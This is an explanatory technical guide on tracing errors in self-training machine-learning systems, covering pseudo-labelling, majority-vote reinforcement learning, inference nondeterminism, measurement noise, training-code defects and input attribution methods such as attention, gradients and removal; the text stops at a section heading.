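# How to trace errors in machine learning systems that train themselves

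## What self-training is and why its errors are hard to trace

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People usually supply the examples, such as photographs labelled with the correct names or questions paired with the correct answers. A self-training system learns partly from data, labels, rewards or notes that it produced itself. Developers use self-training mostly because human labelling is slow and expensive. *CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) puts the time needed to label every pixel in a single Cityscapes street photograph at roughly 90 minutes.

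In each round of self-training, the model produces data and then trains on it, so the system's mistakes end up in its own training data. When the system fails, the cause may be something it learned many rounds earlier and has built on since.

### How training works

The model in such a system is nearly always a neural network, which turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions that use stored numbers called parameters. A small research network has a few million parameters, and a large language model has hundreds of billions. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones on a batch of examples. The developer uses calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change to each parameter would lower the loss, and a gradient step moves all the parameters a little in those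 directions. This is repeated with a new batch each time, for thousands of steps.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment. Each gradient step overwrites the parameters, so without checkpoints nobody can examine the model as it was before it went wrong.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score instead of a target output. The model produces a rollout, which is one complete output or sequence of actions. A reward signal scores the rollout, and the gradient step makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO, a popular variant in which the model answers the same question several times and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every word in a rollout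 gets the same credit, so if a solution reaches the right answer through a bad step, the update strengthens the bad step too.

### The main forms of self-training

Pseudo-labelling is the simplest form of self-training. A developer trains a classifier on labelled examples, has it predict labels for unlabelled ones, and adds its most confident predictions to the training set as if a person had supplied them. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) describes the method for photographs of the sky. A low confidence threshold lets in wrong labels, while a very high one admits mostly easy pictures, so the model learns little and rare cases can drop out of the data.

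Language models can also fine-tune on text they wrote. In STaR, a method from 2022, the model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems. The developer keeps the solutions whose final answers match the answer key and trains the model on them. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds of this on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with 256 problems a round.

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own rollouts without an answer key. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which the model answered each maths problem 64 times. The most frequent answer became the label, and rollouts that agreed with it earned the reward.

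In self-play, a model plays a game against itself and learns from the results, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess and Go in 2017. The model produces all the moves, but the rules of the game determine who won, which is a much more reliable check than a majority vote.

Finally, agents are programs in which a language model acts over many steps, and some rewrite their own notes, prompts or code. *MILES* (2026) builds a memory of instructions from solutions the model was confident in. Wrong solutions do not always do harm there. On one set of competition maths problems, training only on the solutions that were actually correct gave no measurable improvement.

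### Software bugs and learned assumptions

Stanford DAWN's *Using Provenance to Debug Training Data for Software 2.0* distinguishes Software 1.0, the explicit instructions that programmers write, from Software 2.0, which exists only as the parameters of a neural network. To fix a bug in Software 1.0, a programmer can run the program one line at a time, see where the result goes wrong, and change that line. A learned assumption, which is a regularity that a model picked up in training and relies on, has no line to change because nobody wrote it down.

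*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a bug became learned behavior. Small networks were taught to add numbers of three to seven digits, then made their own training labels for longer sums. To label 1133 + 2244, the network added the blocks 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and a fixed rule wrote the results side by side to give 3377, which is correct. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, so the rule produces 33105 instead of 3405.

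The rule ignores the carry, a flaw anyone can find by reading it. But the networks then trained on the rule's output, and over the rounds their accuracy rose and then fell. By then the error was also in their parameters, so correcting the rule would change future labels but wouldn't repair the trained network. Shin and colleagues got steady progress only when they trained with a filter that removed every sum with a carry between blocks.

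A learned assumption is hard to locate partly because every gradient step changes all the parameters at once, based on a whole batch of questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much of the change in a model's output on a question came from training on that same question. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, the share was between 0.09% and 0.38% for the Qwen3 models they tested, and it was 0.83% for a Llama model with batches of 64. The rest came from the other questions in the batch. So an investigator who looks up what the model trained on for a question it now gets wrong will usually see only a tiny part of the cause.

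### What "why did it fail?" can mean

A sky classifier might call thin, high cloud "clear". Someone who asks why may want to know what in the photograph mattered, perhaps the blue that shows through the cloud. They may want to know what inside the network turned that blue into the answer "clear". Or they may want to know what in training produced that mechanism, perhaps photographs of thin cloud that a volunteer had labelled as clear sky.

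Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these feature attribution, component attribution and data attribution. They argue that the methods are closely related, and the simplest versions do work the same way. The researcher greys out part of the picture, disturbs a neuron, or removes a training example and retrains the model, then checks how the output changes. But the methods require very different amounts of computation. Greying out a patch takes one extra run of the finished model. Removing an example takes a complete new training run, and the training set may hold millions of examples, so many data attribution methods estimate this leave-one-out effect instead of measuring it.

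Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A developer who knows that the blue patch mattered knows which photographs to distrust, but not which labels to delete. Self-training makes the question about training even harder, because the example that caused the error may be a photograph that the model labelled "clear" two rounds earlier. To explain that label, the investigator has to go back to the older checkpoint that produced it and ask all three questions again.

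### How one wrong label multiplies

The numbers in this example are invented. The sky classifier starts from 10,000 labelled photographs, and in 100 of them, or 1%, someone has labelled thin cloud as clear. In each round the model labels 10,000 new photographs and trains on them. Suppose each round multiplies the share of photographs with this wrong label by a factor *g*, so after *t* rounds the share is 1% × *g*^*t*.

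| Round | Share of wrong labels, g = 1.5 | Share of wrong labels, g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.64% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 0.41% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 0.26% |
| 8 | 25.6% | 0.17% |

With *g* = 0.8, the mistake has almost gone by round eight, though nobody corrected it. With *g* = 1.5, the eighth batch contains about 2,560 wrong labels, all written by the model. Even if the developer kept all the data since the beginning, the original 100 would make up only 1.3% of the roughly 7,500 wrong labels. An investigator who inspects the newest data will find many thin clouds labelled clear and can delete them all. But those labels result from a mistake that entered eight rounds ago, and the current model will write the same labels again in round nine.

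The formula cannot hold for long, since at *g* = 1.5 the share would pass 100% in round twelve. In practice, *g* is also not constant. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a more careful version of the same loop, in which a checking program (a verifier) catches some wrong answers and misses others, and some of the missed ones return as training labels. If a fraction α of the missed errors returns each round and nothing else happens, they grow by a factor of 1 + α, so α = 0.5 gives the 1.5 of the toy example. But as the system unlearns the errors that the verifier catches, it may also unlearn some that the verifier misses. Over eight rounds of the experiment, this second effect was stronger, and the final error was below the initial level of missed errors.

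Whether *g* ends up above or below 1 probably depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether they are wrong in the same way. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of true labels at random, the gradient step kept its direction. In their analysis, random flips at a 30% rate only shrink the average step, to 40% of its length. When they flipped the same share of labels by one rule, based on the length of the answer, the step lost its direction. Unrelated errors therefore mostly cancel, but errors of the same kind, such as a hundred thin clouds labelled clear, add up. These measurements cover single steps, so they make the link to *g* plausible but don't prove it.

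Stanford DAWN described a similar problem with labelling rules for street addresses. If all the rules use the same database, they repeat its mistakes, and a developer who treats them as independent counts one mistake several times. A self-training model is the same kind of shared source. DAWN proposed recording each label's provenance, meaning where it came from and what made it. In self-training, this record has to include which checkpoint produced the label.

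The amount of training per round also matters. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a speech model labelled which words speakers stressed in recordings. When the model made 50 passes over the data between labelling phases, its label quality fell in one setting from about 0.45 to about 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ten passes gave the most consistent results.

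### Confirmation bias, then and now

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes this loop using a term from psychology, "confirmation bias", for a network that fits its own wrong labels too closely. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network was given human labels for only 500 images. Naive pseudo-labelling ended with an error of 52.44%, while the same type of network trained on the 500 human labels alone had an error of about 44%. The self-made labels therefore seem to have done more harm than good, although the two figures come from different held-out images and the training recipes were not identical. With 4,000 human labels, pseudo-labelling had the lower error, 11.40% against about 19%.

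Arazo and colleagues also found that the network grew more certain of its wrong answers as training went on, which makes confidence a poor guide for finding errors. To counter this, they trained the network on blends of two pictures and their labels, which keeps confidence down, and put at least 16 human-labelled pictures in each batch of 100, compared with about one by chance. Together, these changes reduced the error rate with 500 labels to 13.68%.

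*MTSSL* (2026) still lists confirmation bias as a weakness of such methods and a confidence threshold as the usual remedy. A better labelling model may not solve this, as Tarubinga's results with DINOv2, a strong pre-trained image network, are mixed. On one benchmark, 98% of pixels got a confidence of at least 0.95, which made it hard for a threshold to separate good labels from bad. A cut-off that adapted to the model's confidence scored 82.32, against 87.40 for a strict fixed one. On another benchmark, Tarubinga measured the confident labels as 98.4% reliable on images from the training set but 89.3% reliable on images held back from training, so a developer who checked only the training images would have seen almost nothing wrong.

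Language models show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained models on their own majority votes. The models improved for a while and then got rapidly worse, and the accuracy of the votes was already falling before the collapse. When the researchers masked the wrong votes, performance stayed stable, which is very direct evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse.

Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that, averaged over three models and two sets of problems, the model got worse at 21.6% of the problems it could at first solve and newly learned 0.7%. The weakest model got worse at 53.8% of the problems in one set, while its average score held steady or rose slightly. The strongest got worse at 0.8%. Noise explains only part of any such count. Xu and colleagues gave an untrained copy of their model the same tests as the self-trained ones, using 1,163 problems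 chosen near the edge of its ability. The untrained copy appeared to lose the ability to solve 8 of them, while the self-trained models lost between 88 and 106.

Wilson and colleagues are more optimistic. On five models, they found that the gradient step from majority votes pointed in the same direction, within measurement error, as the step from true answers, because the wrong votes had little in common and cancelled out. This finding and the collapses can both be true. The finding concerns single steps on large batches of varied questions. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble where errors are shared or where training returns to the same questions until the errors accumulate, and Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems.

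An error may also begin without a wrong label. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated majority-vote training many times from an identical start, with two answers close together in the lead. The answer slightly behind won about 30% of the runs, purely because of which answers happened to come up in the first few samples. In their experiments with real language models on multiple-choice questions, they counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. The winning answer later changed on none of the 1,792 decided questions in the sets they kept training on. To trace such an error, developers would need a handful of rollouts from the start of training, which few of them will have kept.

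An investigator works backwards from the failure. They first confirm that the failure recurs and that training caused it, then find out which parts of the input the model relied on. Next they look for when in training the behaviour arose, what rewarded it, and which examples taught it, including those the model wrote in earlier rounds. These steps identify only a suspected cause, so the investigator tests the diagnosis by training again without that cause before making the repair.

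## Confirming that the failure is real and was learned

An investigator first tries to reproduce the failure. This requires the exact checkpoint that failed and everything else that shaped the output: the full prompt, the sampling settings, the tools the model could call, what those tools returned, and the versions of the software that ran it. If any of these other conditions has changed, the replay may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. For agents, the same records also let an investigator replay a run with one component changed.

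One replay is not enough to tell whether a failure is real. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore succeed in one run and fail in another, so it takes many replays to estimate how often it fails.

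Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 30 of 100 replays. Another 100 replays would give a slightly different count, so the investigator reports an interval around the 30%. A common choice, which Xu and colleagues also use, is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share of failures, *n* is the number of replays, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 22% to 40% for 30 failures in 100 replays, and from 21% to 100% for one failure in one replay. The run in which someone first noticed the failure should not count, since nobody would have examined that run if it had gone well. A failure that never recurs may still be real, because after 128 replays without one, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%.

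The investigator then replays the same prompt on a checkpoint from before the suspected training. If that older model fails in 5 of 100 replays, the interval for its failure rate is 2% to 11%, well below the newer model's. The failure therefore became more common between the two checkpoints. If the older model fails just as often, the cause came earlier, perhaps before any self-training.

### Why a model can answer differently at temperature zero

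One replay is often not enough to confirm a failure, because the same prompt can give different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

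The differences start with rounding. If a computer kept only three significant digits, it would add 4 to 1230 and round 1234 back to 1230. Adding another 4 would again change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would then add 8 to 1230 and round 1238 to 1240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of the additions still affects the result.

A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order that suits the size of the batch. One user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other people sent requests at that moment. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences spread through the network's layers and from token to token until they change the text. Thinking Machines Lab says that in ordinary text generation an identical batch gives an identical result, and it therefore disputes the popular explanation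 that the differences arise because graphics chips finish parallel calculations in a random order. When its researchers used software that keeps the same order of additions for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test, a version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, would not have made the answers match, because the seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

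These differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on each text alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and at all 62 the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. A long answer has many steps, though, and a single changed token can change the rest of the text. On school maths problems, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token.

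A test can also miss the effect by accident. Batching changed the gap between the leading scores at about half of all steps with texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16, but changed nothing with texts of 512 tokens. Someone who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that their server was deterministic. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed all the token changes but required roughly twice the memory and computation.

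Above temperature zero, the rounding differences add to the sampling randomness. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these differences significantly affect tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and have almost no effect on tokens near 0 or 1. So a failure that depends on one uncertain word is probably the hardest to reproduce exactly.

### What an untrained model appears to learn

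Xu and colleagues used their untrained, or frozen, copy of Qwen3-8B to measure how much apparent learning and forgetting comes from noise alone. Any change in its results had to be a measurement error. They trained some of the other copies on solutions that matched the answer key, and some, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, on solutions that agreed with the model's own majority vote. For comparison, they also used distillation, training copies on solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

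With one greedy answer per problem, the frozen copy appeared to forget how to solve 9 of 200 maths problems and learn how to solve 6 new ones between two tests. If the copy had been trained, this would have looked like evidence that training made it forget more than it learned. The researchers then tested whether batching was responsible. With 64 requests running at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between right and wrong. With one request at a time, 4 (2%) still changed.

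On 500 similar problems, a developer should therefore expect about ten apparent changes from a model that has learned nothing. Because this estimate comes from only 4 changes in 200 problems, the 95% interval for the rate is wide, at 0.8% to 5.0%, or 4 to 25 changes in 500. With 64 requests at once, the expected number is about 40. The rate also depends on the problems. The model solved most of these 200 reliably, but on the 1,163 problems near the edge of its ability, 18.9% of the greedy verdicts changed.

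The remaining 2% may come from the hosted service that Xu and colleagues used rather than from the model, because the service could have batched their requests with those of other customers. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text twice, by itself, on hardware they controlled, they found no changes between runs. An investigator who can run the checkpoint privately should do so.

Using a single greedy answer was one of seven measurement mistakes that Xu and colleagues found in their own experiments, and each mistake supported a false conclusion.

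| Mistake | False conclusion | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Judging each problem by one greedy answer | An untrained model loses 9 problems and learns 6 | Sample 128 answers per problem and compare with a frozen copy |
| Treating one correct answer in 128 as a new ability | Majority-vote training makes 14% of previously unsolved problems solvable | Apply the same rule to a frozen copy |
| Ignoring answers that hit the length limit | Distillation is the most destructive method | Record how many answers the limit cuts off |
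| Comparing methods on only 112 problems | The methods do not differ | Calculate the necessary number of problems first |
| Training with one random seed | Majority voting does less damage than training with the answer key | Use at least three seeds |
| Testing refusals with ten prompts | Self-training lowers the refusal rate by 10 points | Use more prompts and repeat the test |
| Measuring the noise only once | Requiring two correct answers removes all false gains | Repeat the frozen comparison many times |

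Sampling 128 answers gives each problem a solve rate instead of a single pass or fail. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as solved at 59% or above and unsolved below 41%. A problem between those thresholds kept its previous status, so small fluctuations did not count as changes. Under this rule, the frozen copy lost one of the 200 problems and learned none. One problem that had counted as lost under greedy decoding had a solve rate of 89.8% in both tests.

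New abilities were harder to measure. On a set of competition problems, the frozen copy found no correct answer to 25 of them in 128 attempts. In a second test it solved 7 of the 25 once each, which would have counted as seven new abilities. Requiring two correct answers would have excluded all seven. The researchers then noticed that every training run had started from the same untrained model, which gave them eleven tests of that model and 110 ways to compare one test with another. In these comparisons, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the unsolved problems. They finally tested each problem against the pooled results of all eleven tests, which produced no false gains.

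The length limit produced the most misleading result. The distilled copy had picked up its teacher's long-winded style, so after one round the limit cut off 65.3% of answers, up from 16.5%, and the grader marked those answers wrong. Accuracy on the answers that the copy finished rose from 65.6% to 84.5%.

The results for different seeds matter most for tracing an error. Three runs of majority-vote training on the same data, with different seeds, lost 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 problems for every problem learned. A difference between two checkpoints can therefore show that something changed in this run, but not that the same data would cause the same change again. Xu and colleagues tested one family of models over three rounds, so their exact numbers may not carry over to larger systems. The frozen copy is still worth including because it measures the noise in the investigator's own system.

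### Ruling out causes that were not learned

A failure can be real and frequent without being something the model learned. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded its Claude models' responses in August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), complaints about the responses at first looked like normal variation, and the bugs lay in the infrastructure, including request routing and software compilation. Retraining would not have fixed them. To check for such a cause, the investigator runs the same checkpoint on a separate installation and compares the failure rates.

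The grader takes less compute to check, because an investigator can regrade saved answers without running the model. Many graders take the last number in the text when they cannot find a marked final answer. In one of Xu and colleagues' pilot runs, this shortcut supplied 78% of extracted answers. It was right about half the time when the length limit had cut off the reasoning. A grader that is always too strict lowers the scores of all checkpoints, so its effect largely cancels when the investigator compares them. Random mistakes vary between checkpoints, so they look like learning and forgetting.

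Defects in the training code are harder to recognise because they do change the parameters. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that Amazon uses to check language model training. They found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, 32 of which were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message. In one case, the code left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so GLM-5.3-Flash got no training in when to stop. Someone who noticed endless replies could search the training data for a bad example and find none.

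Another silent defect swapped the rows and columns of stored matrices when the software loaded the model gpt-oss-20b. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed its stability checks. A falling loss is thus poor evidence that the code works. Wen and colleagues instead run a single training step and compare its gradient, the set of directions for changing the parameters, with one from an independent implementation. The relative error is

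*s* = ‖*g* − *g*_ref‖ / ‖*g*_ref‖

where *g* is the gradient under test and *g*_ref is the reference. The test fails if *s* is more than four times the measured noise. In their data, runs without a known defect reached up to 3.44 times the noise, and defective runs that failed the test started at 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, so a result close to the limit needs a second test.

Self-training adds another possible defect, because developers often generate rollouts with one program and train on them with another. If the two programs round numbers differently, they compute different probabilities for the same text. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning runs, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the researchers either made the two programs compute identical probabilities or corrected for the difference mathematically. The mismatch had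 caused the collapse, so searching the training examples would not have revealed the cause.

### Narrowing the search to one operation

Testing every possible cause with a full training run would take far too long. Wen and colleagues start from the records of the failed run and narrow the search first to one processor and phase of training, then to one component of the model, then to one operation, and finally to a line of code. At each step they choose the quickest test that could disprove the current hypothesis. To confirm the cause, they repeat the failed job with only one change and with the diagnostic tools switched off. If they also updated a library, they would not know which change had affected the result.

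They illustrate this with a run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that ran out of memory on eight machines. The logs showed that several processors had each requested hundreds of gigabytes at once, but not which operation was responsible. Such large requests suggested an operation whose memory use grew faster than the length of the text. If that was right, long texts should cause the same error on a single machine, and they did, in about three minutes. This ruled out communication between the machines as the cause. The researchers then read the code and found an operation that reserved space for every combination of a token and a stored entry in the batch. A small calculation on an ordinary processor confirmed it, and the resulting formula matched all 16 logged memory requests exactly.

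The same order of work suits a model that gives wrong answers. The investigator first grades the saved answers again, which needs no new output from the model. The investigator then runs replays on other serving software and on an older checkpoint, and after that compares a single training step against a reference. New training runs are worth paying for only after these checks.

Fifty of the 61 diagnoses identified a specific place in the code. But Wen and colleagues were looking for software defects, and each of their tests compares one part of the system with a trusted reference. No such reference exists for what a model should have learned from its own labels. Their procedure can rule out software defects, and if the older checkpoint still fails less often after that, the investigator has good reason to look for the cause in the training data or the reward signal.

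### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Most of these tests need information that nobody can recover afterwards, so developers have to decide what to save before training starts.

| Record | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Prompts, settings and software versions | Replaying the failure under the original conditions |
| Full text of the rollouts | Grading answers again or reading what the model trained on |
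| Separate rewards for correctness, style and other components | Finding out which part of the score favoured the behaviour |
| Order in which the model saw the examples | Linking a sudden change to the batches just before it |
| Random seeds | Repeating the run closely and judging how much was chance |
| Checkpoints, including the optimizer's internal state | Dating the behaviour, questioning older versions and restarting from them |
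| Provenance of every example | Following a wrong label back to the round and checkpoint that produced it |

Totals and averages cannot replace the detailed records. Xu and colleagues ran their refusal test three times but saved only totals for the first run, so they could not calculate a proper interval for it. If a log stores only a hash of each rollout, a short code computed from the text, it can show that two texts are identical, but the texts cannot be recovered from it. Saving everything need not take much storage. The detailed records of Xu and colleagues' 3.44 million generated answers take up about 15 gigabytes.

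Developers should also test the model separately during training, because the training statistics can look good while the model is failing. In one of Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the first and second rounds. Meanwhile, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, as the model collapsed into endless repetition.

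Even a complete plan of the training data may not match what the model trained on. Wen and colleagues found five silent defects that appeared when training resumed from a checkpoint, such as a wrong position in the data or a wrong step count in the optimizer. After one of these restarts, the loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. It is therefore safest to log each example as the model trains on it.

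## Finding which parts of the input the model relied on

After confirming that training caused a failure, the investigator looks for what the model relied on when it failed. The sky classifier that mistook thin cloud for clear sky may have relied on the blue showing through, or on something irrelevant, such as a smear on the lens. The investigator needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that identifies what actually caused the output. An explanation constructed after the output is called post-hoc, and it can be plausible without being faithful. A heat map that highlights the blue patch will look convincing even if the smear caused the error, because a person would have looked at the blue.

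### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

For language models, many researchers have taken such heat maps directly from a component called attention. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, every token has a position in the text, and the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position and updates it layer by layer. An attention head moves information between positions in four steps:

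1. It computes a query, a shorter vector, from the vector at the current position.
2. It computes a key and a value, two more vectors, for each position it can draw on.
3. It compares the query with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. This gives each position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

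With *q* for the query, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ for the key and value at position *i*, and *d* for the length of the query, this is

weightᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

output = Σᵢ weightᵢ × *v*ᵢ

The heat map shows only the weights. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and a second has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. All of it comes from the second token, but the heat map highlights the first.

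*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how much one attention head contributes to the link between two concepts inside a language model. One factor is the attention weight. Another is how much of the first concept the head passes on in a form that affects the second. If that second factor is zero, the head contributes nothing to the link, however large its attention weight.

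The vector at a position also contains information from other tokens, which earlier layers have mixed in. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found several cases in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku stored important information on line breaks and punctuation marks. A high attention weight on a full stop may therefore mean that the model is using the content of the whole sentence before it.

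Attention can also look the same whether the model fails or succeeds. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model instructed not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed. Average attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Single heads may still differ, because these are averages over many heads, but an investigator would have learned nothing about the cause from the averages.

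### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known criticism of attention heat maps is *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace mostly studied LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text word by word, with one attention layer on top. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

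For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how strongly a tiny change to the word would affect the output), and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the datasets, the average τ ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 between attention and gradients, and from −0.01 to 0.47 between attention and deletion. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention and gradients agreed more closely, with an average τ of 0.50 to 0.79. This suggests that mixing information between positions causes much of the disagreement.

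In the second test, the researchers changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In a scathing film review, the network's attention was on the word "waste". They found other weights that put the attention on "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, firmly negative. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed that prediction by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than a small threshold, 0.01 for text classification. The weights they found often differed from the originals by close to the maximum possible amount. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where moving attention away from a few words changed the prediction, probably because those words settle the diagnosis.

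Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but not the second. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. Their success was unsurprising, because the average film review in the data had 179 tokens, which gave them 179 weights to adjust while keeping only one output number steady. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

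They proposed four tests of their own. First, they forced the network to give every word the same weight. On two sets of news texts, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, by less than 0.01. Attention cannot explain much in a task that the network can do without it, so they dropped both sets. Next, they trained eight networks that differed only in the random seed. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely from seed to seed, which makes the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace less remarkable.

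For the third test, they trained a network to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's, so that the alternative weights came from a trained model. On IMDb film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although their weights differed by 0.405, where the maximum possible difference is 0.69. Alternative explanations therefore exist, but they were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found.

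Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a very simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Sentences from film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
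| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the alternatives on every dataset except the anaemia notes, where the two sets of weights were more alike. So trained attention contains information about which words matter in general. That doesn't make it a faithful account of a single prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating it as the one true account. The dispute was ultimately about what "explanation" means. An attention map can be a plausible explanation, but tracing an error requires a faithful one.

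Later work mostly tried to repair attention or to check it. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that when Serrano and Smith deleted words until the prediction flipped, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient predicted the important words better than the weight alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes another repair, which accounts for the size of the value vectors and so handles the two-token example above. It also mentions critics who question the need for attention for this purpose when gradient measures already exist. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to pick out the sentences of a legal case that explain a prediction, then removes those sentences to see whether the prediction changes. This is a sensible use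 of attention because it only guides what to remove, and the removal provides the evidence.

### Gradients and removal

Gradient saliency measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. It uses the same calculus as training, but the result is a direction for changing the input instead of the parameters. A single backward pass through the network covers every pixel or word.

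Because this method measures only the effect of tiny changes, it can miss parts of the input that the model relied on. Suppose the classifier's score for "clear" equals the amount of blue in the photograph, up to a maximum of 1. In a photograph with 2 units of blue, adding or removing a little blue doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0, even though removing all the blue would lower the score from 1 to 0.

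Integrated Gradients, a popular method, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral input, called the baseline, to the real one:

attribution = (*x* − *x*′) × average gradient between *x*′ and *x*

Here *x* is the real amount of blue and *x*′ is the baseline. From 0 to 2 units, the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the difference between the two scores. SHAP, another widely used method, has the same property. It adds the parts of the input in many different orders and averages how much each part changes the output when added.

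An investigator can also remove or replace a part of the input and run the model again. This takes one run per part, but the result is easy to interpret because it is the actual change in the output. Choosing the replacement is difficult. A grey square over part of a sky photograph looks a lot like a cloud, so the label may change because of the square rather than what it covers. Trying several replacements is better, such as a patch from another photograph or a blurred version of the same patch. In a text, the investigator can swap one name for another and keep the sentence grammatical. Removing a cue may also leave the output unchanged if a second cue is enough to produce it.

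Jain and Wallace found that gradients and deletion agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on the τ scale. But they don't treat either measure as ground truth, and agreement between two imperfect measures is only moderate evidence for both.

### Swapping internal states between two runs

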